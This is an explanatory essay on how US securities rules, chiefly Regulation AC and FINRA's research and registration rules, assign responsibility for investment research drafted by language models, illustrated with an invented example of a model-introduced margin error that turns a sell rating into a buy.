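# How securities regulation assigns responsibility for AI-generated investment research

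## What counts as investment research, and why does the law care who wrote it?

Investment research is written analysis of a stock, a bond or the company that issued it, meant to help a reader decide whether to buy, hold or sell. A typical note on a company explains the business, forecasts its earnings, estimates what the shares should be worth (the target price) and sums up the result in a rating, often a single word. In the United States, publishing such a note brings legal duties. Regulators wrote most of these duties with human authors in mind in the early 2000s, after press reports that some analysts had been recommending shares they did not believe in.

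Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this writing. A model cannot register with a regulator or be fined, so some person or firm must be responsible when an analysis it drafts is wrong. Rules about authorship, review, recordkeeping and fraud determine who that is.

### Who writes research, who reads it and who regulates it

Most published research comes from broker-dealers, which are firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves. These firms are called the "sell side", and the funds and asset managers they serve are called the "buy side". Large research departments publish a lot. According to Markets Media's *AI is 'Game Changer' for JP Morgan Research* (2025), JP Morgan has more than 1,000 analysts producing 130,000 pieces of content a year, and its research department sends clients about 1.5 million emails a day. *Generative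 AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied reports by analysts at 21 brokerages and found that the top five had issued nearly 80% of them. Its database omitted several smaller brokers, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

Investment advisers, who are paid to advise on securities and are regulated under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, also write research, much of it for their own portfolio managers and clients. Independent publishers sell newsletters and reports to anyone who subscribes. The legal consequences depend heavily on who publishes the research. The same report can carry the full set of research duties when a broker-dealer distributes it and almost none when a newspaper prints it.

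The main readers of investment research are institutions such as pension funds and asset managers, and many of them now use software to read it. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reports findings from Brunswick Group, a communications consultancy, that 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research and 46% said they were more likely to skip a company's earnings call and review an AI-generated summary instead. Four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as sell-side summaries. An investor may therefore trade on a wrong number from a broker's note after reading only a second model's summary of the note, which may omit the analyst's caveats.

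Two bodies regulate American investment research. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, writes its own rules and enforces the fraud laws. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under SEC oversight. The SEC approves those rules before they take effect. FINRA has written most of the detailed rules on research. Rule 2241 covers research on shares, Rule 2242 covers research on bonds, and Rule 1210 covers the registration and qualifications of analysts and their supervisors. These rules bind FINRA's member firms and their staff. They don't apply to an investment adviser with no broker-dealer business, but the SEC can still regulate it.

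### The definition of a research report

The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), usually shortened to Regulation AC, defines a research report as a written communication, including an electronic one, that analyses a security or its issuer and gives the reader "information reasonably sufficient upon which to base an investment decision".

A text can count as research without recommending anything. The SEC's first draft of the definition included a recommendation, but the final version dropped it to match the wording Congress had used. A note that lays out a company's margins and valuation without saying "buy" can therefore qualify. The definition covers bonds as well as shares. The SEC judges each communication on its facts and has no complete list of what qualifies, but it named several kinds that generally don't, such as commentary on a broad market index.

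The legal definition of a research report does not depend on how the report was written, so one drafted by a model can qualify just as an analyst's can. Regulation AC, however, defines a research analyst as a "natural person", meaning a human being, who is primarily responsible for the report's content. A model can therefore produce a research report but cannot be its research analyst, and much of the difficulty with AI-generated research comes from this mismatch.

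### What the dot-com scandals left behind

The emphasis on a human author grew out of conflicts of interest in the late 1990s, when the same banks that published research on technology companies also earned fees for selling those companies' shares to the public. An analyst who praised a company could help the bank win its business, and the analyst's pay could depend on how much business came in. The SEC and Congress began to examine these conflicts in 1999. The SEC was particularly concerned that many investors did not know favourable coverage could serve as marketing for the bank's investment bankers, and that, according to news reports, some analysts had published views they did not hold while telling institutional clients something materially different.

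Regulators and Congress responded quickly. In May 2002 the SEC approved a first set of rules on analysts' conflicts of interest from the New York Stock Exchange and NASD, the body that later became FINRA. On 24 July it voted to propose Regulation AC. Six days later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose section 501 gave regulators a year to adopt rules on analysts' conflicts. Those rules had to limit who could supervise analysts and evaluate their pay, set periods in which a firm underwriting an offering could not publish research on it, and require disclosure of specified conflicts. Regulation AC took effect in April 2003. It mainly requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their personal views. NASD's rules were expanded several times and became FINRA Rule 2241 in 2015.

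While the rules were being made, the SEC and other authorities also brought actions against twelve investment banks and two individuals. The Global Research Analyst Settlement resolved these actions through court judgments in October 2003 and September 2004. The banks paid fines and accepted continuing obligations, called undertakings, that went beyond what other firms had to do. The best known undertaking barred investment bankers and research analysts from communicating directly, with narrow exceptions that often required a lawyer or compliance officer to sit in as chaperone.

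The parties never meant these undertakings to be permanent. According to the SEC (2025), the judgments provided that undertakings would expire once new rules superseded them, and the SEC had promised to agree to changes in the others unless it thought the changes contrary to the public interest. A court removed some of the undertakings in 2010. In June and December 2025 the banks asked to be released from the rest, and the SEC consented on 5 December 2025. The federal court in Manhattan has since approved the change.

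The banks mainly argued that Rule 2241 now dealt with the same conflicts for the whole industry, so a stricter regime for a handful of firms added cost without protecting anyone. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks said that the settlement still prevented a banker, for example, from asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call or listening silently while an analyst spoke to a company's management. Rule 2241 leaves firms to build their own information barriers and permits harmless contacts like these.

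Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that ending the settlement's chaperoning requirement could let tainted research return. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that FINRA's rules already bar bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and that they cover more than 250 research firms the settlement never covered. Levitt had cited a 2014 share offering in which an analyst improperly solicited business. Cook responded that analysts at several banks bound by the settlement did the same in that offering, and that FINRA punished both those banks and firms outside the settlement under its ordinary rules. Cook is defending his own organisation's rules, and the example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because neither the chaperones nor FINRA's rules prevented the misconduct. FINRA's rules did allow it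 to punish the firms, however, and Cook adds that none of the later enforcement cases on research relied on the settlement.

Banks that were party to the settlement now follow the same research rules as mid-sized brokers that were not, so the question of who is responsible for a model-drafted report no longer needs a separate answer for the settling banks.

### How far models have moved into research departments

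Firms vary widely in how much they use language models in research, which matters for responsibility because it affects how much of the work a human has seen.

The lightest use of AI in research is extraction, where the model reads filings, earnings calls or old research and pulls out figures or summaries, and the analyst does the rest. This is the most common use of generative AI (software that produces new text or images) among FINRA's members, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's (2025) account of FINRA's oversight report for 2026. JP Morgan's research department uses AI to search decades of its own published work and to score central bankers' speeches as hawkish or dovish.

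Drafting goes further, because the model writes sentences that may reach the client after an analyst edits and adopts them. In late 2024, UBS introduced a tool that generates a "first read" of company earnings. Celent's *AI Powered Analyst* (2026), an award citation that draws on the bank's own account, credits UBS with 20 AI uses built into analysts' daily work and more than 60,000 publications a year, but does not break down how many of those publications contain model-written text. The practice seems to be widespread in China. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* ("AI is an assistant, not a stand-in"), a commentary by 李 (2026) in the *Securities Times*, describes AI as deeply involved in first drafts, meeting notes and valuation models at brokers there, and complains that invented industry data is going out to the market under analysts' signatures.

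In the most automated cases, the model produces the whole report. *AI智能体全自动写研报 质量已媲美真人* (2026), a July article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, summarised a research paper on one such system. The system consists of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of steps with little human involvement. They work in sequence: one gathers news, another prepares and checks the data, another writes the report and the last edits it. The demonstration was a monthly review and outlook for a gold fund. According to the paper, readers in a blind comparison could hardly tell the result from human work. That is a claim about style and structure, not about whether the numbers were right.

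The broadest current figure on generative AI use comes from FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. This figure is a poor guide to how widely research desks use it. It counts firms and not people, so a two-person brokerage weighs as much as a global bank. It also covers every kind of use, from customer service to coding, and most members publish no research. More than 1,300 firms have joined a single FINRA fraud-intelligence centre, whereas Cook counts a little over 250 research firms outside the settlement.

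Evidence about analysts themselves is thinner and older. In *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 sell-side analysts at 140 firms; the results first circulated in 2024. About 58% used AI at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). Fifty-six analysts had AI summarise text, but only 13 had it draft client reports or memos, and 6 had it develop independent stock recommendations. These figures describe the profession two or more years ago, and analysts' use of AI has almost certainly changed since.

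Published reports offer a less direct measure, but one that does not rely on analysts' own accounts. FactSet, a financial data vendor, added a generative AI tool called Mercury to its platform in December 2023 at no extra cost to subscribers. In Xue and colleagues' sample of reports, which ends in October 2024, the share citing FactSet then rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. The researchers could see the citations but not what analysts had typed into Mercury, so some of that rise may have come from people using FactSet without the AI tool. In placebo tests on three rival data vendors, they found no similar change in the content or quality of reports, so a general trend across all platforms is a less likely explanation for the changes they did find.

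### A worked example: one wrong margin

An invented example will illustrate the later rules. A broker-dealer's model drafts a note on a manufacturer with annual revenue of $2.0bn and 50 million shares trading at $58 each. The company has no net debt, so all of its value belongs to shareholders. The broker values companies like this one at 12 times operating income, which is profit before interest and tax. The broker rates a share a buy if the target price is above the market price and a sell if the target is below it.

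The company's annual filing gives an operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) of 11.4%. The model's draft has 14.2%.

| | With the filing's margin | With the draft's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Operating income | $228m | $284m |
| Value at 12 times operating income | $2,736m | $3,408m |
| Target price per share | $54.72 | $68.16 |
| Compared with the $58 market price | 5.7% below | 17.5% above |
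| Rating | Sell | Buy |

The 2.8-percentage-point error adds $13.44 to the target and turns the sell into a buy. An error of three-quarters of a point would also have been enough, because the rating changes at a margin of about 12.1%.

The note is a research report by any reading of the definition, since it analyses an issuer and gives a reader enough to act on. Its arithmetic is correct, as 14.2% of $2.0bn is $284m and every later step follows. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing the note with the filing.

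The analyst whose name goes on the note may sincerely think the shares are cheap, and no banker pressured anyone to say so. Section 501 and Regulation AC responded to a different failure, in which analysts published opinions they didn't believe. How much contact a person had with the wrong number depends on how the firm used the model. If the model only extracted the margin, an analyst built the valuation on it and could have checked the filing. If the model drafted the text, the analyst read a fluent paragraph that already contained the figure. If agents produced the entire note, perhaps nobody at the firm opened the filing.

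## Who certifies a report that a model wrote?

The research analyst must certify the manufacturer note from the worked example before it can go to clients. Regulation AC requires a broker-dealer to include this certification with any research report it distributes to people in the United States. The certification contains two statements, one about the analyst's beliefs and one about the analyst's pay.

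### What the analyst signs

In the statement about belief, the analyst attests that all views in the report accurately reflect his or her personal views about the securities and companies covered. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that this covers both the rating and the analysis supporting it. An analyst who rates a stock "buy" but argues for selling it may therefore have certified falsely. The certification must appear on the front page or on a page that the front page clearly refers to.

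In the statement about pay, the analyst attests that no part of his or her pay, whether past, present or future, is tied even indirectly to the particular recommendations or views in the report. An analyst who can't attest to that must instead disclose the source, amount and purpose of the pay and warn that it could have influenced the report. Firms may still reward analysts for picking stocks well, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Regulation Analyst Certification* (2005). The Commission itself has neither approved nor disapproved these staff views.

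Both statements concern a person's beliefs and incentives, so they can miss a bias that enters through software. Suppose a firm's prompt tells its model to be lenient toward companies that the firm hopes to win as banking clients. An analyst could still truthfully make both statements if they earned a fixed salary, did not know about the instruction, and found the draft convincing.

The research analyst who must certify a report is the human being primarily responsible for its content, under a definition that FindLaw (2025), a legal reference site, lists as still in force. The SEC's first draft used "principally", but the agency changed it to "primarily" so that the test would depend on what someone did on a particular report, regardless of job description. If several analysts are primarily responsible, all of them must certify. Junior analysts who helped don't have to, although the fraud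 laws still apply to them.

Whoever was primarily responsible for a report must certify it, even if the report names no one. The certification need not contain that person's name. SEC staff allow an assistant to insert the certification for an analyst who is out of the office, provided the firm has a record made at the time, such as an email, showing that the analyst authorised it. A firm whose publishing system adds a standard certification to every model draft would presumably need similar evidence that a person had approved each one.

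### Public appearances and video avatars

Analysts also talk about stocks on television, at conferences and on client calls. Within 30 days of the end of any quarter in which an analyst made a public appearance, the broker-dealer must record the analyst's statement that the views expressed were sincere at the time and that no part of his or her pay was related to them. For public appearances, there is no alternative statement for analysts whose pay was related. If the analyst doesn't provide the statement, the firm must notify the regulator that examines it and disclose the omission in that analyst's research reports for the next 120 days. SEC staff count webcasts and conference calls with clients as public appearances, even if they are password-protected, unless fewer than 15 people take part.

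AI has already complicated this part of the rule. Fortune's *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* (2025) describes a system in which software turns an analyst's reports into a script, the analyst approves it, and an avatar with the analyst's likeness delivers it on video. According to Celent, UBS first released such videos to clients in early 2025.

It isn't obvious whether an avatar video is a public appearance. The rule covers "any participation by a research analyst" in a seminar, a forum, or a broadcast or other interview, and an analyst who approves a script hasn't participated in any of these in the ordinary sense. The script might instead count as a written communication in electronic form, in which case it could be a research report and need its own certification. The safest course for a firm is probably to certify the script and include the video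 in the quarterly statement. An analyst who has read the script and agrees with it can sincerely do both.

### The model as a junior analyst

When a model drafts a written note and an analyst edits it, the most natural reading of Regulation AC is that the human who takes responsibility for the note certifies it, just as if a junior analyst had done the model's share of the work.

Under SEC staff guidance, if a supervisor makes a material change to a report after the analyst has certified it, the analyst must certify it again. If the analyst no longer agrees with the report, another natural person who is primarily responsible for its content, "such as the supervisor", may certify it instead, and the staff would expect the original analyst's name to be removed. Responsibility can therefore pass to somebody who did not write the first draft.

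The comparison has limits. The supervisor in the staff's example has changed the report, and must still be primarily responsible for preparing its content. An analyst who approves forty model drafts in a day without changing them has hardly prepared anything. The fraud laws also apply personally to a junior analyst who invents a number, but not to a model, so the person who signs for a model has nobody below them to share the blame. In practice, responsibility is therefore easiest to trace under this reading.

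In 2003, commenters worried that analysts could not certify reports that supervisors or review committees had altered. The SEC replied that an analyst may certify such a report if, at the end of the revisions, he or she "still believes" that it reflects his or her personal views. The test is what the analyst believes when signing, regardless of who or what wrote the words. An analyst who is persuaded by the argument in a model's draft holds its views as genuinely as one persuaded by a colleague.

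But the SEC wrote "still" with an analyst in mind who already had an opinion and could check whether the editing had changed it. An analyst who starts from a model's draft may have no earlier opinion to compare it with, and may agree only because nothing in the text looked wrong. Regulation AC sets no minimum amount of thought, but it requires the analyst to attest to all of the views in the report, so someone who has read only the rating and the summary cannot honestly certify the valuation.

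In the manufacturer example, the analyst reads the whole draft and is persuaded that the shares are worth $68.16. Her pay doesn't depend on the rating. Both of her statements are true, and the broker-dealer has complied with Regulation AC, yet its clients receive the wrong rating. Her false belief that the margin is 14.2% doesn't make her certification false, because she certifies that the report reflects what she believes.

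Suppose a supervisor finds the 11.4% margin in the filing after the analyst has signed. Correcting the margin changes the rating to sell. SEC staff give a reclassified rating as their example of a material change, so the firm can't publish the corrected note under the old certification. Smaller corrections are harder to judge because the staff set no numerical threshold for when an analyst must sign again. Changing the margin from 14.2% to 13.9%, for example, would lower the target by $1.44 without changing the rating.

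The SEC wrote in 2003 that having to certify personally would give analysts an incentive to examine the basis for their recommendations more closely. That is plausible, but the incentive is indirect, because a careless analyst who believes the report can still certify it truthfully. Carelessness has to be dealt with under the fraud laws, which can cover baseless recommendations as well as insincere ones.

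### One minute per report

The SEC periodically estimates how much time its paperwork requirements take. In its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024), it estimated that broker-dealers produce 847,000 research reports a year and that the United States has 5,872 research analysts. It allowed one minute to certify each report, the same as in 2003. On average, an analyst would certify about 144 reports a year, which would take less than two and a half hours. At the SEC's estimate of $549 an hour for an analyst's time, each certification costs about $9.

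The SEC's one-minute estimate counts only the work that the rule adds, which is inserting the certifications and disclosures. It doesn't include reading the report or comparing it with a company's filings, so it shouldn't be treated as the SEC's idea of an adequate review. But the estimate makes sense only if the person certifying already knows what is in the report, as an analyst who wrote it would. An analyst who receives a finished draft from a model has to read it first. If checking took half an hour per report, an analyst would need 72 hours a year to check 144 reports. If the firm used models to publish five times as many reports with the same staff, each analyst would need 360 hours.

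The 847,000 figure is rough. The SEC multiplied 3,388 broker-dealers by an average of 250 reports each, the same average it used in 2003. Since most broker-dealers publish no research, the total is closer to an assumption than a count. The SEC has revised other figures far more, raising its estimate of analysts' public appearances from 519 a quarter in 2003 to 19,084 in 2024. It invited public comments on the 2024 estimates and received none.

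### The model as the firm's own model

Regulation AC already has an arrangement for research that comes from a model. It began with the discount broker Charles Schwab (2002), which told the SEC that its stock ratings came from a formula that applied 24 fixed-weight criteria to more than 3,000 companies. No analyst followed the individual stocks, so the ratings didn't reflect anyone's personal views. Schwab proposed that the firm instead certify that the views came from its quantitative model.

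When a research report has no identified analyst because it is based on a firm's quantitative or technical model, the SEC allows the firm itself to certify that the views in the report accurately reflect the model. The firm must also certify that no part of its compensation was, is or will be related to the specific recommendations. But if the firm ties an analyst's pay to the model's performance, that analyst must certify personally, because the SEC takes the pay arrangement as a sign that the report expresses the analyst's subjective views through the model's design.

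A firm whose language model produces a report with no identified analyst could try to use this passage, but the SEC was responding to systems like Schwab's. In 2004 the staffs of NASD and the New York Stock Exchange examined Schwab's ratings under their own research rules and described in detail what made the system acceptable to them. They concluded, in a letter now published as FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Mark W. Riepe, Charles Schwab & Co., Inc* (2004), that the ratings were research reports but that the people who had developed the model were not research analysts, because no individual among them was primarily responsible for the substance.

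Several facts about Schwab's model mattered to that conclusion. All the data came from three outside providers, and Schwab had specified every input in advance. Computer technicians in San Francisco ran the model each week, while the analysts who had designed it worked in Chicago and were not on the committee that could change the formula. Nobody could raise or lower a particular stock's grade or learn it early. The staffs limited the letter to Schwab's facts and expressly excluded Regulation AC, so it offers guidance only by analogy.

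A language model in ordinary use would fail most of these conditions. Someone chooses the company, the documents and the wording of the prompt, and changing any of them can change the conclusion. Language models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so an employee who wants a "buy" can run the model until it produces one. Schwab's ratings were unpredictable too, but that unpredictability stopped insiders from exploiting them, whereas a language model's variability gives the user several answers to choose from.

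A few months earlier, the two regulators had warned in FINRA's *Notice to Members 04-18* that "not all mathematical models are inherently objective", since a person who selects the inputs could steer a model towards a desired result. They declined to exempt quantitative research as a class and preferred to judge each model separately. A firm could bring a language model closer to the Schwab standard with controls that a chatbot on an analyst's desktop usually lacks: fixing the model version, the prompt, the data sources and the list of companies, running the model on a schedule, and barring staff from rerunning it.

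Even then, clients would learn less from the firm's certification than they do when a formula produces the rating. An auditor can recompute Schwab's 24 factors and check whether a stock's grade follows from them. But any output of a language model reflects the model, including a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact). The 14.2% margin in the manufacturer note accurately reflects the model that produced it, so the firm could truthfully certify the note even though nobody had opened the filing.

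The SEC's passage concerns "the firm's" model, which also raises the question of whether a rented model counts. UBS's research tools run on Microsoft's AI services, including OpenAI's models, according to Celent. A bank in that position could argue that its own prompts, data and workflow make the whole system its model. That argument is reasonable for a tightly controlled system but weak for a general-purpose chatbot that thousands of other companies also rent.

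Firm certification fits best where a fixed formula produces the rating and a language model only turns the results into prose. Morningstar, an investment research company, already publishes a simpler kind of research without a named author. In a quantitative stock report, it attributes the report to no single analyst and names its head of quantitative research as the person who oversees the methodology. This disclosure is not a Regulation AC certification, and the statistical model behind the report draws on ratings by human analysts, but readers still learn who is responsible for the method. The SEC's passage on quantitative research doesn't require a firm that certifies for its model to name anyone.

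### A report that nobody prepared

A more radical reading relies on the rule's exact words, which apply the duty to certify to a research report "prepared by a research analyst". A research analyst is a natural person, so if AI agents choose the company, gather the data, write the note and publish it, arguably no natural person prepared it and no certification is due. The Schwab letter gives this reading some support, because in it the regulators accepted that a research report can exist without a research analyst.

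The history of Regulation AC suggests that the rule does cover reports without a human author. Commenters asked the SEC to confirm that the rule would not cover research from quantitative models. The SEC instead let firms certify such research themselves, which would have been pointless if the rule did not apply to it. This argument is weakened by the fact that the SEC put the arrangement in its explanation of the rule, while the text of Regulation AC contains no provision for certification by a firm.

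Suppose that software does nearly all the work on a note, and an employee only picks the company and writes the prompt. She is primarily responsible for the note if "primarily" compares her only with other people, but perhaps not if the comparison includes the software. Responsibility isn't the same as share of the labour, though, since a senior analyst can be primarily responsible for a note that juniors mostly wrote. By that logic, someone who chooses, checks and approves a model's report should sign it. This reasoning doesn't extend to everyone involved with the model, because under the Schwab letter, designing a model did not by itself make anyone a research analyst.

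The argument that nobody prepared a report is therefore strongest when a system runs without a person choosing or approving individual reports. Accepting it would mean that only firms that kept an analyst involved needed a certification, which would reward firms for removing the person most likely to notice the wrong margin. I expect the SEC to resist that outcome, and a cautious firm to name a human who reads and signs each report.

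### Buying the report from a vendor

A broker-dealer can also distribute research that it didn't produce. In 2002, commenters on the proposed rule told the SEC that brokers would stop offering outside research if they had to keep track of other companies' analysts. The SEC added an exemption to the final rule a year later, with two conditions. The outside analyst's employer must share no officers or employees with the broker-dealer. The broker-dealer must also maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent its own people from influencing the analyst's activities or the content of the reports.

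SEC staff later said that the broker-dealer must clearly and unambiguously identify the research as a third party's, and that it loses the exemption if it sends the research to clients under its own name. It can include a cover letter on its own letterhead without losing the exemption.

An AI company would usually share no staff with the broker-dealer, but whether the arrangement meets the other condition depends on what the broker-dealer buys. If a vendor picks the companies, produces finished reports and sells them under its own label, the broker-dealer may have no influence over the content. If the broker-dealer rents a model and its employees write the prompts, the vendor has supplied a tool, much as a software company supplies a spreadsheet. The employees influence every report, and no written policy can prevent that without making the tool useless. If the broker-dealer then publishes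 the output under its own brand, that is a second reason the arrangement fails.

Some arrangements fall in between, such as a vendor that writes reports to a broker-dealer's template and rating scale. NASD and the New York Stock Exchange addressed similar cases under their own research rules in the 2004 notice. They treated outside research as the firm's own if the firm adapted or altered it so that an investor could reasonably think the firm had produced it. That guidance doesn't apply to Regulation AC, but a broker-dealer that dictates how a vendor's model reaches its ratings would struggle to show that it has no influence over the content.

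The exemption covers research by a "third party research analyst", who must also be a natural person. A vendor whose AI agents write every report may employ no such person. The exemption then wouldn't apply, and the broker-dealer would again have to argue that nobody prepared the report. The vendor could solve this by making an employee primarily responsible for each report.

That employee would not have to certify anything if the exemption applied. The broker-dealer would be exempt, and Regulation AC places no duty on a vendor that is neither a broker-dealer nor affiliated with one. The manufacturer note could then reach the broker-dealer's clients under the vendor's label, with the wrong margin and no certification.

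## What do the research rules require of the content, the author and the firm's conflicts?

A careless analyst can still certify truthfully under Regulation AC, but FINRA's research rules deal with carelessness more directly. They require broker-dealers to have procedures for getting facts right, and an analyst who ignores those procedures breaks the rules herself. The rule for shares is *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, last amended in 2019, and the rule for bonds is *2242. Debt Research Analysts and Debt Research Reports*.

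### Facts, ratings and risks

Rule 2241 requires a firm to maintain and enforce written procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that purported facts in its reports are based on reliable information. The procedures must also ensure that any recommendation, rating or price target has a reasonable basis and comes with a clear explanation of the valuation method and a fair presentation of the risks.

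The duty concerns procedures, so one false figure doesn't prove that a firm broke the rule, and a firm with no procedures breaks it even if every number it publishes is right. When a model drafts the research, compliance depends a lot on what the firm told its staff to do with the model's numbers.

The model may have produced the 14.2% margin in the manufacturer note without consulting any document. The firm would then have trouble calling its information reliable, since FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report, lists hallucinations and outdated training data among the technology's risks. Or the model may have read the annual filing and picked up the margin of a single division. The firm could then argue that the figure was still "based on" a reliable source, but this argument is weak because it would excuse almost any misreading.

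In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded members that its rules apply to generative AI whether they develop it themselves or get it from a third party. The notice created no new requirements and did not specify how to check a model's numbers. A firm could sensibly link every figure to a page of the filing and have a person or an ordinary program recompute it, which would catch the wrong margin in the manufacturer example.

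The reasonable-basis duty covers judgements as well as facts. With the draft's margin, the shares are a buy only if the company is worth more than about 10.2 times its operating income, and the filing's margin raises that threshold to about 12.7 times. The broker values the company at 12 times, so someone at the firm should be able to defend that number, for example by pointing to the prices of similar companies. If the model chose the number, a person still has to check whether it makes sense.

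Explaining the method is easy in this example, because a reader can redo the multiplication. It is harder if an analyst asks a model what the shares are worth and then asks it to explain the answer. The model may describe a cash-flow valuation that it never carried out. The rule calls for an explanation of the method "used", so a firm would do better to calculate the target in a spreadsheet and have the model describe that calculation.

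Models can write a plausible risk section for almost any company, covering competition, raw material costs and the economy. Those risks may all be real, but a general list omits how far the manufacturer's margin can fall before the buy rating no longer holds. A drop from 14.2% to about 12.1% is enough, and a fair presentation should probably include that.

A report that contains a rating must also include information that the firm should take from its own records, not from a model's training data. The firm must define each rating, including its time horizon, in a way consistent with the word's plain meaning. It must give the percentage of all its rated securities that fall under "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the percentage of companies in each group that were banking clients in the past 12 months. If the firm has had a rating or price target on a stock for at least a year, the report must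 also include a price chart that marks each change to the rating or target.

### The exception for institutional bond research

Rule 2242 imposes the same duties on bond research, except that it doesn't mention price targets. It exempts bond reports from most of its requirements if the firm sends them only to institutions that have agreed to receive them on that basis. The firm may infer consent from the biggest institutions if it reasonably believes they can judge bonds independently, they have confirmed that they do so, and they haven't objected after receiving written notice. Other institutions must consent in writing.

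Rule 2242 exempts institutional bond research from the reliable-information and reasonable-basis duties, among other provisions. Several conflict rules still apply, as do the fraud laws and FINRA's other rules. A firm that sends institutions bond research from an outside provider must still have procedures to screen it for false statements, but Rule 2242 contains no matching duty for institutional research that the firm writes itself. A model-drafted bond note for a pension fund can therefore go out under weaker content rules than a stock note for the same fund. The bond note's first page must warn that it isn't subject to all the standards for retail research, but the prescribed warning mentions only independence and disclosure, not the missing duty to check facts.

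### Who has to register and pass the exams

FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires a person to register as a research analyst if their primary job is to provide investment research and they are primarily responsible for preparing the substance of an equity report. FINRA (2023) restated the requirement as also covering someone whose name appears on the report. An analyst named on a report drafted by a model must therefore be registered even if she wrote none of it.

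New analysts take a general securities exam and a two-part analyst exam, the Series 86 and 87, unless they qualify for a waiver. FINRA's *Series 86 87 Content Outline* assigns 18 of the Series 86's 85 questions to collecting information, 28 to verifying and analysing data, and 39 to valuation and forecasting. FINRA already makes verification a large part of what it expects analysts to know, and analysts who work from a model's drafts will need it more than most.

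Bond analysts don't have to register as research analysts. FINRA's *Research Rules Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) confirmed this and said FINRA was considering a similar registration requirement for them, but the current rule still covers only equity research, so the person who checks a bond note written by a model may never have taken the analyst exams.

It is less clear whether someone who designs the system prepares the substance of its reports. An engineer who makes software fetch filings and format tables doesn't, in any ordinary sense. But suppose an employee writes the standing instruction to value manufacturers at 12 times operating income and to rate a share a buy whenever the target price exceeds the market price. She has decided the valuation method and the meaning of the rating for every company the system covers, which seems to be substance even if she never sees an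 individual report.

FINRA requires an employee who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy to register as a securities trader, along with the person who supervises that work day to day. The registration category for research has no such provision. Since FINRA explicitly covered designers in the trading rule, this omission suggests that designing a research pipeline doesn't by itself require registration. The Schwab letter supports this reading, since the regulators accepted that the developers of Schwab's model weren't research analysts. But those developers had built a fixed formula and handed it over, while an employee who adjusts a prompt before each batch of reports is much more directly involved in the content.

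Registration applies only to people whose primary job is research. A software engineer who makes important analytical choices could therefore fall outside it because of her job description, whether or not those choices count as "substance".

Rule 2241 defines "research analyst" differently, with no primary-job test. It covers an associated person (someone who works for the firm or under its control) who is primarily responsible for a report's substance, and any associated person who reports to such an analyst, directly or indirectly, in connection with preparing it. An engineer on the manufacturer analyst's team could be a research analyst under Rule 2241, subject to its limits on personal trading, without having to register or pass the exams. If he did the same work in the technology department, reporting to nobody in research, he might fall outside both definitions. The present wording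 can therefore make the outcome depend on the firm's organisation chart, which it shouldn't.

### Bankers, traders and the companies themselves

Rule 2241 requires firms to promote research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions" and to manage the conflicts that could distort it. Investment bankers can't review or approve reports before publication, supervise analysts or influence their pay. They can have only limited input into which companies the firm covers, and research managers must make the final decisions. An AI agent could propose companies to cover, but a research manager would have to make the final choice.

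These rules also cover the prompt that tells a model to be lenient with prospective banking clients, even where Regulation AC does not. The firm must identify and manage conflicts in the preparation of research, and a prompt is part of that preparation. If bankers had asked for the prompt, the firm would also have failed to insulate its analysts from them, even if no banker had read a draft.

The rating percentages that firms must disclose might eventually expose a prompt that is lenient toward banking clients, because the share of those clients among the buy ratings would look unusually high. But that share counts only companies for which the firm has done banking work in the past year, so it wouldn't reveal leniency toward companies the firm was still trying to win as clients.

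Firms must also restrict the review of drafts by other people outside research, except legal and compliance staff. This restriction could cover an engineer who reads unpublished drafts to find out why the software fails, so a firm should decide in advance which drafts engineers may open. The rule for bond research is stricter and bars bankers, salespeople and traders from reviewing drafts.

A company may see parts of a draft about itself, but only to verify facts. Those parts can't include the summary, the rating or the price target, and legal or compliance staff must receive the full draft first. The manufacturer could spot the wrong margin this way, but it has little reason to report an error in its favour. If it did report the error, the analyst would need written authorisation from legal or compliance to change the proposed rating from buy to sell.

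Analysts can't trade against their own published recommendations, and firms must prevent analysts, their supervisors and others who can influence a report from profiting before clients have had a reasonable chance to act on it. People who "can influence" a report are those who must review it, or who have exercised authority to review or change it. Someone who edits only the prompt template doesn't clearly fit that definition. Separately, Rule 5280 prohibits the firm itself from building up or selling a position because it knows a report is coming. Under FINRA's guidance, that rule also covers research-department writing that reaches too few people to count as a research report.

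Quiet periods also apply to research that software publishes automatically. A firm that helped sell a company's shares generally can't publish research on that company for at least 10 days after an initial public offering, or for at least three days after a later offering that the firm managed. The rule has exceptions, such as for important news if legal or compliance staff approve, but an agent that publishes after every earnings release would need a control that blocks it during quiet periods.

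The report must disclose the conflicts that remain, such as an analyst's shareholding, recent banking fees from the company, or the firm's ownership of 1% or more of the company's stock. It must also disclose any other material conflict that the analyst, or someone at the firm who can influence the report, knows or has reason to know about. A conflict recorded in a database that the model can search doesn't fall under this last requirement until one of those people has at least reason to know of it.

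Renting a model may also create a conflict. A bank whose research tools run on Microsoft's services, as UBS's do, may also publish a rating on Microsoft. The specific disclosures the rules require mostly cover payments from the rated company to the firm, not the reverse. Buying ordinary software probably isn't a material conflict, but a large discount or a joint venture might be.

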